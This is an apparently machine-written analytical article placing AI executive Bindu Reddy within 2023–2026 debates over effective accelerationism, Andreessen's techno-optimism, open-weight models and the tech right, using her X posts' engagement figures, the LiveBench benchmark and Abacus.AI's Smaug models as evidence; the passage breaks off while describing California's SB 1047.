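# Bindu Reddy's place in accelerationist and tech-right online debate about AI

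## Bindu Reddy and the online push for faster AI, 2023–2025

Bindu Reddy is the chief executive of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco software company that sells access to AI models and to agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. She also posts about AI on X, formerly Twitter, where she has about 250,000 followers. According to the company's *About Us* page, she was head of product for Google Apps (Docs, Spreadsheets, Slides, Sites and Blogger) from 2005 to 2009. She later co-founded and ran Post Intelligence, which made software that helped social media influencers plan their content and was acquired by Uber in 2017. At Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, she was general manager for AI Verticals, and her organisation launched two machine-learning services, Amazon Personalize and Amazon Forecast. She founded Abacus.AI with Arvind Sundararajan, a former Google and Uber engineer.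 According to an earlier version of *About Us*, subscribers to the company's ChatLLM product can use all the leading language models in one place.

Reddy was posting at a time when many people in technology were arguing, mostly on X, that AI should move faster and that governments should not interfere. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything stronger than GPT-4. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-line warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". Critics objected for quite different reasons, but observers often lump together three of the strands of opposition: effective accelerationism, Marc Andreessen's techno-optimism, and the campaign for open models, whose best-known advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

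### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022 with an announcement by a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos. The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had become very worried about AI. Jezos has admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was running an AI hardware start-up, Extropic. Another founder of e/acc used the name Bayeslord.

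Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the philosophy behind e/acc's jokes in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter tends to rearrange itself to draw more energy from its surroundings and turn it into entropy. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter has become better at this. They see life, evolution and intelligence as cases of the same process, along with companies and states, which they treat as large organisms competing for resources. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, because it moves resources towards whichever of these organisms civilisation finds useful.

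The case against regulation comes from a theorem in genetics. In the founders' wording, Fisher's fundamental theorem says that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members:

rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

Selection cannot act on a population whose members are all equally fit. Beff applies this idea to society in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, arguing that regulators suppress variety and rely on simple models of a system too chaotic for anyone to steer, so over-regulation makes civilisation slower to adapt. For Beff, accelerating means following the "will of the universe", and it matters little whether the resulting intelligence is human, since e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

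A reader commenting beneath the text compares its argument to a doctor declining to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wills that the body's nutrients return to the soil. The physics might be correct, but the advice would still be monstrous, because what people should want doesn't follow from what nature favours. The text also applies Fisher's theorem only by analogy, since the theorem concerns heritable differences under natural selection, not product safety rules.

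The movement put most of its energy into quarrels. In a March 2023 audio discussion, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalled how the founders met, saying, "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety". They called people who think AI could end in catastrophe "doomers", and anyone who wants to slow things down "decels", short for decelerationists. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a November 2023 party called "Keep AI Open" at a San Francisco nightclub, where a banner read "Accelerate or Die". Roose wrote in *The Automation Race* that adherents wanted AI software to be open source and not controlled by big corporations.

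The founders' considered position was milder than the e/acc label suggested. Bayeslord insisted that e/acc did not oppose alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and called "reliability engineering" valuable. The New Atlantis found that many people who adopted the label did not work on AI at all, and explained its appeal as a reaction to years of public hostility towards the technology industry. For them, putting "e/acc" in a profile probably expressed unapologetic support for building things more than a view about entropy.

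### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reached similar conclusions with little reference to physics. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, Andreessen (2023) called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. This is the weakest step in the essay, because people can worry about AI without thinking it is alive. They need only suppose that a system trained to reach objectives might reach them in ways its makers did not want.

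The political half of the essay is stronger, and it supplied much of the vocabulary of the later disputes. Andreessen borrows economists' story about American Prohibition. Baptists wanted the ban on alcohol because they sincerely thought drink was destroying society, while bootleggers wanted it because they sold illegal alcohol, and the bootleggers won. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source rivals. Economists use the term regulatory capture when established companies shape rules that then protect them from competitors. Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent, which Congress passed to rein in the big banks and which, he says, left them larger.

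Andreessen grants one risk, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but he thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He sees Chinese dominance of the technology as the greater danger. He would therefore let big companies and start-ups build as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors, and would have "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". His bootlegger test also applies to him, because his firm invests in AI start-ups. He ends by promising that the firm will back as many AI builders as it can.

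The second essay is broader and angrier. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only perpetual source of growth and that free markets are the best way to get more of it. He concluded that slowing AI causes deaths, and he described deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". This argument counts only the deaths caused by delay. Delay does cause deaths if AI cures diseases, but whether moving faster saves more lives than it loses depends on how likely serious harm is, and Andreessen had already dismissed the largest harms in June. His list of enemies includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", as well as regulatory capture and monopolies.

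Andreessen's manifesto lists Beff Jezos and Bayeslord first among its "patron saints", and he put "e/acc" in his X profile. But while these founders of e/acc look forward to intelligence leaving biology behind, Andreessen says that humans will always be the masters of technology and that the combination of technology and markets "may be the most pro-human thing there is".

Andreessen also says that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy and that its adherents may be left or right wing. Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer seems right, because an essay that names socialism, central planning and "statism" as enemies is political even if it doesn't support a party.

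Andreessen's writing is a poor guide to what other technology executives think. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives write and speak, scored texts by how strongly they favour a techno-supremacist outlook and by how balanced they are. Both Andreessen texts in the sample fell at the one-sided extreme. The scores varied so widely that the study rejects the idea of a single executive bloc, although texts very rarely contradicted the doctrine's core ideas outright. A chief executive's optimism about AI is therefore ordinary, and is weak evidence of whether she agrees with Andreessen.

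### LeCun and the case for open models

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. On 29 October 2023 he posted an attack on the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In the text DailyAI reproduced, he accused them of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He told Hinton, Bengio and others who had warned about AI that they were giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open research.

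LeCun argued that warnings of catastrophe lead to rules that make it impossible to release models openly. A few companies on the American West Coast and in China then control the systems through which people get their information, which he thought threatened democracy and cultural diversity. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he blamed calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among companies that trust only themselves to build AI safely.

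Andreessen had made the same charge four months earlier without naming the three men. Neither of them proves it. A company's leaders may be sincere about the danger even if the company lobbies and would gain from a rule, and a rule can be sensible even when an incumbent likes it. Meta had an interest on the other side, since its strategy relied on releasing the weights, or trained parameters, of its LLaMA models for outsiders to download and run or modify. People often call such open-weight models open source, though the term strictly requires more than the weights.

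LeCun made the positive case more carefully in testimony to a US Senate committee on 19 September 2023 (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He named safety and access as the two defining issues and argued that openness helps with both, because more people can test an open model and fix its flaws, and because businesses and researchers who could never afford to train such a system can build on one. He said a shared base becomes an industry standard, as the internet did. He added that this "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced". He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. He also praised the voluntary safety commitments the Biden White House had obtained from AI companies.

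LeCun's tone has since hardened. In a 2026 speech to a United Nations open-source event, he compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press and called them "medieval obscurantism" (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He had left Meta by then, so his former employer's interests can't fully explain his view.

### Shared ground and party politics

E/acc, Andreessen and LeCun all support open models, but for different reasons. E/acc holds that openness maintains the variety adaptation depends on. Andreessen wants competition and access to learning for students everywhere, while LeCun is concerned about who controls information. They differ more on rules. LeCun asked senators for common standards in the same season that Andreessen listed "risk management" among the ideas demoralising society. Someone can accept LeCun's position in full and still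 find e/acc's thermodynamics silly, and many programmers defended open code long before either position existed.

Party politics is a separate matter. "Tech right" is a loose name for the founders and investors who moved towards Donald Trump and the Republican Party around the 2024 election. Forerunners included the investor Peter Thiel, who backed J. D. Vance and Blake Masters in 2022. In July 2024 Elon Musk founded America PAC, a political fundraising group, to support Trump's campaign, and he supplied 91 per cent of the contributions it had declared by December. Andreessen also moved to Trump's side. The encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, citing The New York Times, gives one reason unrelated to AI, President Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires. In January 2025 the investor David Sacks became Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

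The dates are a reason not to treat the tech right and the accelerationists as one group. Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development sixteen months before he founded the group that campaigned for Trump. E/acc was two years old by then, and an informal Twitter poll had found its adherents split about evenly between left and right. A 2023 post in favour of faster AI is therefore poor evidence of how its author felt about Trump.

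### Three tests for Reddy's position

Reddy's description of her own position, the arguments in her posts, and the people who repeat or answer them help place her in this debate.

Any label for Reddy should be based mainly on her own words. Andreessen called himself an effective accelerationist, but no known source shows Reddy doing so. That is evidence against describing her as a member of the movement, though it is not decisive, since people can share a movement's views without adopting its name.

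A post helps place Reddy in one strand only if its argument is specific to that strand. Opposition to a safety bill such as California's SB 1047 would fit all three. A claim that civilisation has a duty to accelerate would point to e/acc, and an endorsement of Trump to the tech right. Reddy also has a commercial reason to want many competing models, because her company sells access to them. The theme is an old one for her business. *Press*, the company's list of its media coverage, includes a June 2019 Business Insider headline about raising money "to liberate AI from Big Tech's grip". The phrase is the outlet's and not necessarily Reddy's, but it appeared almost three years before e/acc did.

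Reposts and replies are the easiest evidence to collect and to over-read. They can show that an argument spread and among whom, but not that its author belongs with the people who shared it. Altman, for example, once jokingly replied "you cannot out-accelerate me" to a Beff Jezos post, yet LeCun accused him and two other men of trying to regulate open AI out of existence.

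## What Reddy's most-liked posts show about reach and politics

SuperX, a site that tracks accounts on X, listed Reddy with 192,376 followers in an entry dated 12 April 2026. A second tracking site showed about 247,000 in June. Reddy may have gained about 55,000 followers in two months, or the April figure may already have been out of date. By either count, her audience is about as large as that of Beff Jezos, the e/acc founder, whom SuperX lists with 213,573 followers. The two audiences may have few people in common.

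SuperX also lists Reddy's sixteen most-liked posts and the sixteen with the most replies. For most of them it gives a view count, the number of times X displayed the post. One person can account for several views, and a view doesn't mean that anyone read the post or agreed with it. The most-liked list covers less than 0.1 per cent of the 17,589 posts Reddy had published by then, and other users in effect chose it, so it is better evidence of what spread than of what she usually writes about.

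The table lists the seven most-liked posts, then three from further down the ranking. The last column is each post's like count divided by its view count, both from SuperX.

| Post | Date | Views | Likes | Likes per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cat video | March 2025 | 24.6 million | 264,129 | 1.07% |
| Defence of Elon Musk | October 2024 | 51.5 million | 22,775 | 0.04% |
| Complaint about CNN | November 2024 | 31.1 million | 18,654 | 0.06% |
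| Joke about language models | June 2025 | 702,000 | 13,053 | 1.86% |
| Machine-learning video | July 2022 | not recorded | 12,421 | – |
| ChatGPT joke | August 2023 | 807,000 | 11,404 | 1.41% |
| Apple–OpenAI deal | May 2024 | 5.0 million | 10,745 | 0.22% |
| Praise of X | June 2024 | 26.3 million | 9,421 | 0.04% |
| Skilled immigration | December 2024 | 1.2 million | 8,169 | 0.71% |
| AI replacing doctors | October 2024 | 1.2 million | 6,946 | 0.59% |

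### Mostly jokes and industry news

The cat video has 63 per cent of all the likes on the sixteen posts. Reddy's caption joked that the billions spent on AI had gone into "these beautiful cat videos". Four of the other posts are also jokes, mostly for people who build or use AI systems, such as a video about how machine learning works "in the real world". Two others are about learning the subject, and one of them recommends YouTube over textbooks.

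The Apple post is industry gossip, and Reddy got it half right. On the eve of an OpenAI product launch in May 2024, she wrote that a deal between the two companies had apparently "just closed" and that "The new Siri will be from OpenAI". Apple did announce a partnership with OpenAI on 10 June, but it built the new Siri on its own models. Siri could pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agreed. In two similar posts, Reddy called Apple's Vision Pro headset a flop and mocked Meta for laying off AI staff soon after hiring others at enormous salaries.

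None of the sixteen most-liked posts is about AI regulation or the risk of an AI catastrophe. The closest to a warning is a May 2025 post in which Reddy predicted that college will become obsolete and manual work will pay more than office work, and wrote that "We are not quite prepared" for this. The list of most-replied-to posts includes one on regulation, her March 2024 attack on an Indian approval rule. It had 5,136 likes, only 366 fewer than the last post on the most-liked list. So her posts on regulation can draw a large response, but they aren't what most people have seen from her.

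The post about doctors comes closest to Andreessen's techno-optimism. Reddy wrote in October 2024 that "It would be great for humanity if AI replaced doctors ASAP". She argued that doctors have to memorise too much and often make mistakes, that AI makes fewer, and that the medical system is "completely rigged to restrict supply". Andreessen also thinks that faster is better and that established interests use rules to keep out competitors. But unlike Andreessen a year earlier, Reddy didn't say that people who slow AI down are responsible for deaths, and economists with no interest in AI have long complained that the medical profession limits its own numbers. The post is good evidence that she wants AI in medicine quickly, but it doesn't show whether she'd want the same speed for the most powerful models, which are the main subject of the dispute over safety.

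### Why three posts had so many views and so few likes

The posts about Musk, CNN and X received three quarters of the recorded views on the most-liked list but about an eighth of the likes. If the Musk post had received as many likes per view as the cat video, it would have had roughly 550,000 likes instead of 22,775.

If each of Reddy's 192,376 followers had seen the Musk post once, they would have accounted for less than 0.4 per cent of its views. X must have shown it mainly to people who didn't follow her, or to some people many times.

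The like rate usually falls as a post reaches people beyond those who already enjoy the author's writing. This may explain some of the gap but not all of it, because the cat video also went far beyond her followers and still got a like for every 93 views. The subject isn't enough to explain the gap either. Her December 2024 post on immigration was political and contentious, with 1,928 replies, but its like rate was sixteen times that of the Musk post. The format doesn't explain it, since the immigration and doctors posts were also plain text.

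A post that spreads through ridicule can get very few likes per view. In July 2024 Reddy shared an AI-generated video of spaghetti, called it "pretty stunning" and predicted that museums would display AI art. It had 6.8 million views and 4,004 likes, or 0.06 per cent, the same rate as the CNN post. Other users quoted it 1,757 times, nearly once for every two likes, which often happens when people share a post to mock it. They quoted the Musk post only 221 times, about once for every hundred likes, so it is unlikely to have spread through mockery.

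That leaves a reply or repost by a very large account, or a push from X's recommendation system. When a famous user replies to a post, X often shows the original above the reply. The original then gets a view each time someone sees the reply, although most readers came for the reply and may like only that. Musk is the obvious candidate because he has one of the largest followings on X, and the three posts were about him, his platform and a news channel of the kind he likes to attack.

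This is a reasonable guess, but SuperX's figures can't confirm it. They count replies and reposts without identifying who made them, and no known source shows Musk answering any of the three posts. The figures could look the same if X's software had recommended the posts widely without his involvement. They do suggest that ordinary sharing was not the cause. The Musk post had about 11 reposts for every hundred likes and the cat video about 13, so people who reacted to the two posts shared them at similar rates, and only the number of views is unusual.

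The post's 51.5 million views therefore don't measure support for what Reddy said about Musk. Likes are a better guide, and the post had fewer than a tenth as many as the cat video.

### What the political posts say

Reddy published her post about Musk on 6 October 2024, the day after he joined Trump on stage at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. She wrote that he was getting "an insane amount of hate for his political views" and asked people to stop "attacking, censoring and canceling" others over politics. His views were already well known. In July, *Elon Musk spars with venture capitalist Vinod Khosla over Trump* (McKenna, 2024) had described him restating his case for Trump in a public quarrel with Khosla, a prominent investor and Democratic donor. Many readers would have taken Reddy's defense of a leading Trump supporter a month before the election as a sign of sympathy. But she defended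 his right to hold his views without endorsing them, and someone who planned to vote against Trump could have written the same thing.

The CNN post goes a little further. Two weeks after Trump won, Reddy, who was travelling abroad, complained that the channel had "no real news or reporting" and spent its time "fear mongering about Trump's cabinet picks or campaign promises". Calling this fear-mongering implies that the fears were exaggerated, which is a judgement about Trump as well as CNN, though still a long way from supporting him. Her main complaint was that CNN filled its day with chatter about Twitter and that the rest of the world got its picture of America from that coverage.

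The June 2024 post praising X has a similar theme. Reddy called the site a "free speech public square" where people gave their opinions "without fear of retribution". Musk himself made a stronger version of this argument. After Jim VandeHei, the head of the news company Axios, said in a speech that having an account and an opinion doesn't make someone a reporter, Musk told X users "You are the media now", according to TheWrap's *Axios CEO Calls ‘Bulls—‘ on Elon Musk’s Claim*. Reddy never said that X users could replace reporters. In all three posts, she approves of Musk and his platform and distrusts their critics.

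These attitudes were common on the tech right, but also among X users with no interest in technology policy. None of the three posts mentions AI, so they aren't evidence of a connection between Reddy's politics and her views on AI.

Her posts on immigration do connect the issue to AI. On 25 December 2024, as Trump's supporters argued on X about visas for skilled workers, Reddy mocked people who opposed "highly skilled" immigrants. She pointed out that such immigrants had helped build leading AI models and her own company's products, and said that without them there would be "NO utopia, AGI, and AI-building-AI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Many people who worry about AI consider AI that builds better AI the most dangerous step, because people might lose control of the process. Reddy listed it alongside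 utopia as something America would miss out on. Of her sixteen most-liked posts, this one sounds the most accelerationist, though she made the remark in passing during an argument about visas.

Musk took the same side in that argument, against nationalists who also backed Trump. On this issue, Reddy agrees with the technology wing of Trump's coalition, but also with many of his opponents. In the quarrel McKenna covered, Khosla complained that Trump "hates immigrants like me".

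In September 2025 Reddy attacked the Trump administration's new $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. She wrote that "US TECH DOMINANCE TAKES A MASSIVE HIT" and predicted that India and China would take the lead. She described the fee as annual, as the commerce secretary had at first, but the White House said the next day that employers would pay it once for each new application. The post had 1,866 replies and only 2,305 likes, so it was probably much less popular than her defence of Musk, at least among those who saw it. Her sympathy for Musk did not make her a reliable supporter of the administration he had helped to elect. She judged the policy by what it would do to the technology industry, as one might expect of a chief executive who hires engineers.

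### Musk's reply in March 2026

On 19 March 2026, Musk replied to Reddy's complaint about Google's Gemini 3.0 model. Inshorts' *Indian-origin ex-Google exec criticises firm for lagging in AI race* quotes her asking what stopped the company from "ditching all side hustles and training 100 models from 100 teams in parallel" and picking the best result. Musk answered that Google would win the AI race in the West, "China on Earth and SpaceX in space".

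Reddy's suggestion to try many versions and keep the best is ordinary engineering practice, though it faintly resembles e/acc's idea that progress comes from variety and selection. By June 2024 she was already asking why Google was behind, in a post that drew 550 replies. In both cases she complained that a company with so much money and talent should be making better products, and she didn't ask for fewer rules.

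The exchange shows that Musk sometimes sees and answers her posts, which makes it more plausible that he did so in 2024. He was disagreeing with her about Google's prospects, and replying to her doesn't make them allies. Because Musk certainly answered this post, it could also have been used to test the explanation for the low like rates, but the newest post on either of SuperX's lists is from September 2025, so they don't show how his reply affected the post's views and likes.

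Musk may not have thought his forecast through. By July, according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), he was calling Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", though he had said the previous September that it could never win. Anthropic could still lose to Google later, but Musk had changed his mind about the contest within a few months.

News sites covered his answer more than her question. NDTV's *Elon Musk Picks His Winners In The Global AI Race* discusses each of the three parts of his prediction and quotes other users' reactions, but never mentions Reddy or that Musk was replying to anyone. *Elon Musk says China will win the AI race* (2026), a story on an investment site, names her once, as "user Bindu Reddy", before moving on to Nvidia's and Tesla's chips. Inshorts, the exception, puts her criticism in the headline and quotes her in the text, but the headline identifies her only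 by her Indian origin and her former employer.

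## Ties to Yann LeCun and other open-source advocates

In June 2026 Reddy called herself an "open source AI zealot" in her X profile. The version SuperX recorded in April doesn't have the phrase and mentions only her company and earlier jobs. She may have added it in between, or the April record may have been out of date. The phrase is the closest thing to a political label she is known to have chosen for herself, and it points to the campaign for open models more than to e/acc. But "zealot" is partly a joke, and a 2026 profile is weak evidence of her views in 2023; her company's work and her earlier posts are better evidence.

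### LiveBench

The best-documented link between Reddy and LeCun is LiveBench, a benchmark for language models released in June 2024 by staff of Abacus.AI and a group of academic researchers that included LeCun. It was designed to limit contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data, so that the model can repeat an answer it has seen without being able to work it out. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) cites evidence that contamination had already distorted other tests. Models did much worse on programming puzzles published after their training data ended, and their success on older puzzles correlated with how often each one appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

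LiveBench uses recent material such as school mathematics competitions, news articles, film synopses and newly published datasets. For one task, a program inserts spelling mistakes into the summary of a new scientific paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, renewing the whole test in roughly six months. They also hold back new questions for a month, so about a sixth of the test is always private.

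Every LiveBench question has an answer that a program can check. Other benchmarks use a second language model to judge the answers, which can make mistakes and tends to favour long answers and its own. But because LiveBench needs checkable answers, it can't measure much that has no single right answer, such as the quality of an essay. Contamination is also still possible, since most of the questions are public at any time and a developer can train a model on puzzles of the same type. White and colleagues claim only that the test is "contamination-limited".

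The paper has eighteen authors. Eight list Abacus.AI as their affiliation, four New York University, three the University of Maryland, and one each Nvidia, the University of Southern California and Columbia. LeCun is one of the four from New York University, where he is a professor, and he doesn't list Meta. Reddy is not an author, but she runs Abacus.AI, which sponsored the work. *Bindu Reddy*, a sponsored article published in February 2026 on the data-science website KDnuggets, describes her as "someone who runs LiveBench". That is fair in the sense that her company pays for the benchmark, but it could wrongly suggest that she designed it.

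LeCun worked with Reddy's employees on a technical problem. This doesn't show that he and Reddy worked together personally, much less that they agree about regulation. A researcher who wanted strict controls on AI would also need tests that models can't pass by memorizing the answers.

Nor did the results do much for the case that open models were catching up. These are five of the fifteen best scores that White and colleagues reported in late 2024, out of 100:

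| Model | Weights | Overall | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | closed | 64.7 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (Anthropic) | closed | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | open | 51.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 (OpenAI) | closed | 50.6 | 46.1 |
| Dracarys2 72B (Abacus.AI) | open | 50.1 | 56.6 |

Closed models took the first eleven places. Meta's Llama, the highest-ranked open model, narrowly beat the newest GPT-4o but scored more than thirteen points below the top model.

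The last row of the table shows a conflict of interest, because Abacus.AI was funding a benchmark that ranked one of its own models. That model came fourteenth overall but third in coding. As a safeguard, White and colleagues release the questions, the code and the models' answers, so anyone who suspects favouritism can redo the scoring. *Position* (2026), a paper by other researchers about how much evidence should support a claim that a model is the best, uses LiveBench results for 58 models.

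Reddy had shown an interest in open collaboration before LiveBench. In December 2023 she invited anyone on X to help write a paper about language models, an unusually public way for a chief executive to recruit researchers. She said she was ideally looking for more than 1,000 collaborators and promised that her company would supply the computing power. The post received 1,052 replies, according to SuperX. It isn't known whether any of the people who replied worked on LiveBench.

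### Smaug and the commercial interest in open models

Abacus.AI also releases open-weight models. In February 2024 it published Smaug-72B, made by further training a descendant of Qwen-72B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Smaug-72B was the first open model to average more than 80 per cent on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. That leaderboard used fixed, public questions, so its scores were vulnerable to the contamination that LiveBench was designed to limit.

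Abacus.AI published its training method as well as the weights. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to improve a model, uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives them. But the gap can widen while both probabilities fall, making the model less likely to produce the better answer. Abacus.AI's version adds a penalty whenever the probability of the better answer drops below its starting level. Competitors could use the method for free, so the company's support for openness went beyond its chief executive's posts.

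Abacus.AI used the Smaug name again on 10 September 2026 in a press release, *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The company introduced three new open models optimised for business agents and said it was also making them available across two products it sells, its enterprise platform and its Super Assistant.

Abacus.AI gains when good models are cheap and open. It charges customers for access to many models and for agents that run on them, so the models are one of its main costs. It can run an open model on its own machines or choose the cheapest host, and it can adapt the model and sell the result under its own name, as it did with Qwen. The savings can be large. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its closed rival o1.

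Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online education company Coursera, made the general point that month in *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek’s Big Week*. He argued that open weights are turning the underlying models into a commodity, which benefits companies that build applications on them. He also complained that some American companies had exaggerated hypothetical dangers to push for regulation that would stifle open source. LeCun had made a similar complaint in 2023, when he warned of regulatory capture. Ng invests in companies that build applications on these models, so he has a financial interest too.

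Reddy's commercial interest in open models does not make her arguments wrong, including those about monopoly, and almost everyone prominent in the dispute has a financial stake in it. Her interest is also less one-sided than that of a company that only releases open models. Abacus.AI sells access to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could keep doing so if open models disappeared, though these suppliers could then raise their prices or win over its customers with their own agents. Her commercial motive matters more for deciding whether she belongs among the accelerationists. Someone in her job would probably favour open models without ever having read Andreessen or the founders of e/acc, so her support for open models is weak evidence that she shares their philosophy.

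### What she has said about open models

Reddy was among the many people in technology who celebrated R1. In the Analytics India Magazine newsletter *DeepSeek Just Did What OpenAI Wouldn't*, Naik (2025) quotes her as saying that the model "is on par with o1 and is open-source!!" She added, "It blows my mind that Chinese make great, open and transparent tech."

The comparison with o1 was reasonable. Naik reports that R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, slightly more than o1. The term "open-source" was less precise. DeepSeek released the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell the model, and described its methods in some detail, but it did not release the training data.

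LeCun drew a different lesson from the same release. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Shaastra's *The open-source edge in AI* (2025), he wrote that people who thought China was overtaking the United States were "reading this wrong" and that "Open-source models are surpassing proprietary ones". DeepSeek had built some of R1's smaller versions on Meta's Llama, which supported his point about nationality. But "surpassing" was too strong, because R1 had roughly matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and closed models had held the top eleven places on the benchmark LeCun had helped to create only weeks before. Ng thought both things were happening. He wrote that China was catching up and that he was "thrilled" by the open release.

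A year later Reddy was more careful than LeCun had been. KDnuggets quotes her announcing that the "Open Source Tsunami Is Real" and calling Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, the best open one in the world. But she conceded "a considerable gap" between open and closed models, though she thought the direction was clear. After trying Kimi and Qwen for a day, she wrote that she was "back to my old faithful", Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5. She can consistently campaign for open models while using a better closed one, and admitting that she does so makes her praise of Kimi more believable. It also suggests that "zealot" describes what she wants to happen more than how she works.

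According to KDnuggets, Reddy wants open and decentralised AI to prevent monopolies and encourage competition, and she suggests running small models on personal computers to keep data private. The article is advertising, so its account of her views is no doubt flattering, but the reasons it gives are practical and don't depend on e/acc's theory about the direction of the universe. The emphasis on competition is closer to Andreessen's case for openness than to LeCun's.

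She also sounds more like Andreessen than LeCun on China. KDnuggets lists her predictions that if the United States lost its lead, the dollar would stop being the world's reserve currency, the stock market would collapse and China would become the only superpower. Yet the open models she recommends in the same article (Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen) are all Chinese. The article presents American open-source development as the remedy. Her position is coherent, but it gives her a reason to be uneasy about the releases she celebrates. LeCun doesn't have that reason because he dismissed the national contest.

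Reddy's most combative remark in the article is about safety. She claims that OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed because it thought the model too dangerous, and says that although models ten times more powerful are now freely available, "There has literally been no danger whatsoever!" She has the history slightly wrong. The model OpenAI famously withheld as too dangerous in 2019 was GPT-2, which it released in full within the year. It did keep GPT-3 closed, but gave commercial reasons as well as the risk of misuse.

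Her broader point has some force, because early fears about models of that size do look exaggerated now. But "no danger whatsoever" is hard to reconcile with the same article, which says she is keenly aware of deepfakes and misinformation. A good record with weaker models is also limited evidence about much stronger ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI risk, titled one section of his essay *On DeepSeek’s r1* "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He wasn't answering Reddy. He usually argues that anyone with the weights can cheaply train away a model's safeguards, and that nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. Her argument from experience doesn't address this objection, which is about what can be done after a release turns out badly. LeCun's argument that openness lets more people find and fix flaws addresses it only partly, since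 people who already have copies can refuse the fix.

Neither these remarks nor the 25 different posts on SuperX's two lists mention LeCun, Andreessen or e/acc, though she could easily have praised or argued with any of them elsewhere. The listed post most closely connected to LeCun is her August 2025 jibe about AI lay-offs at Meta, where he still worked at the time.

### Her followers

Several leading advocates of open models follow Reddy on X, including LeCun, Ng, Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm. Musk also follows her and replied to her in March 2026. These connections alone do not show that she is central to a movement.

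But Amanda Askell and Evan Hubinger also follow her. Both work at Anthropic, one of the three companies whose leaders LeCun accused of trying to capture regulation. Askell is a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and Hubinger studies how AI systems might come to deceive the people who train them. Reddy has followers on both sides of this dispute, so a follow does not imply agreement. People in AI also follow accounts for news about models, to keep an eye on opponents, or because a post once amused them. A follow shows that someone once chose to subscribe to her posts, and makes it more likely that they have read a few. It would be evidence of a shared outlook only if people who disagreed with her were much less likely to follow her.

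Reddy also doesn't choose who follows her. She follows 320 accounts, according to SuperX. Those would be better evidence of her interests because she chose them, though she too may follow people to disagree with them.

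## Reddy in the disputes over SB 1047 and open-weight models

LeCun and Ng, who both follow Reddy, campaigned publicly against SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. A limited search found no posts by Reddy about the bill, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, or the July 2026 dispute over open-weight models. Search engines index only a small share of posts on X, so she may have commented on all three. Newspapers are known to have quoted only one of her posts on regulation, which is about India.

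### SB 1047 and the objection to it

According to Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to stop people from using AI for purposes such as cyberattacks or perfecting biological weapons. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut the model down.

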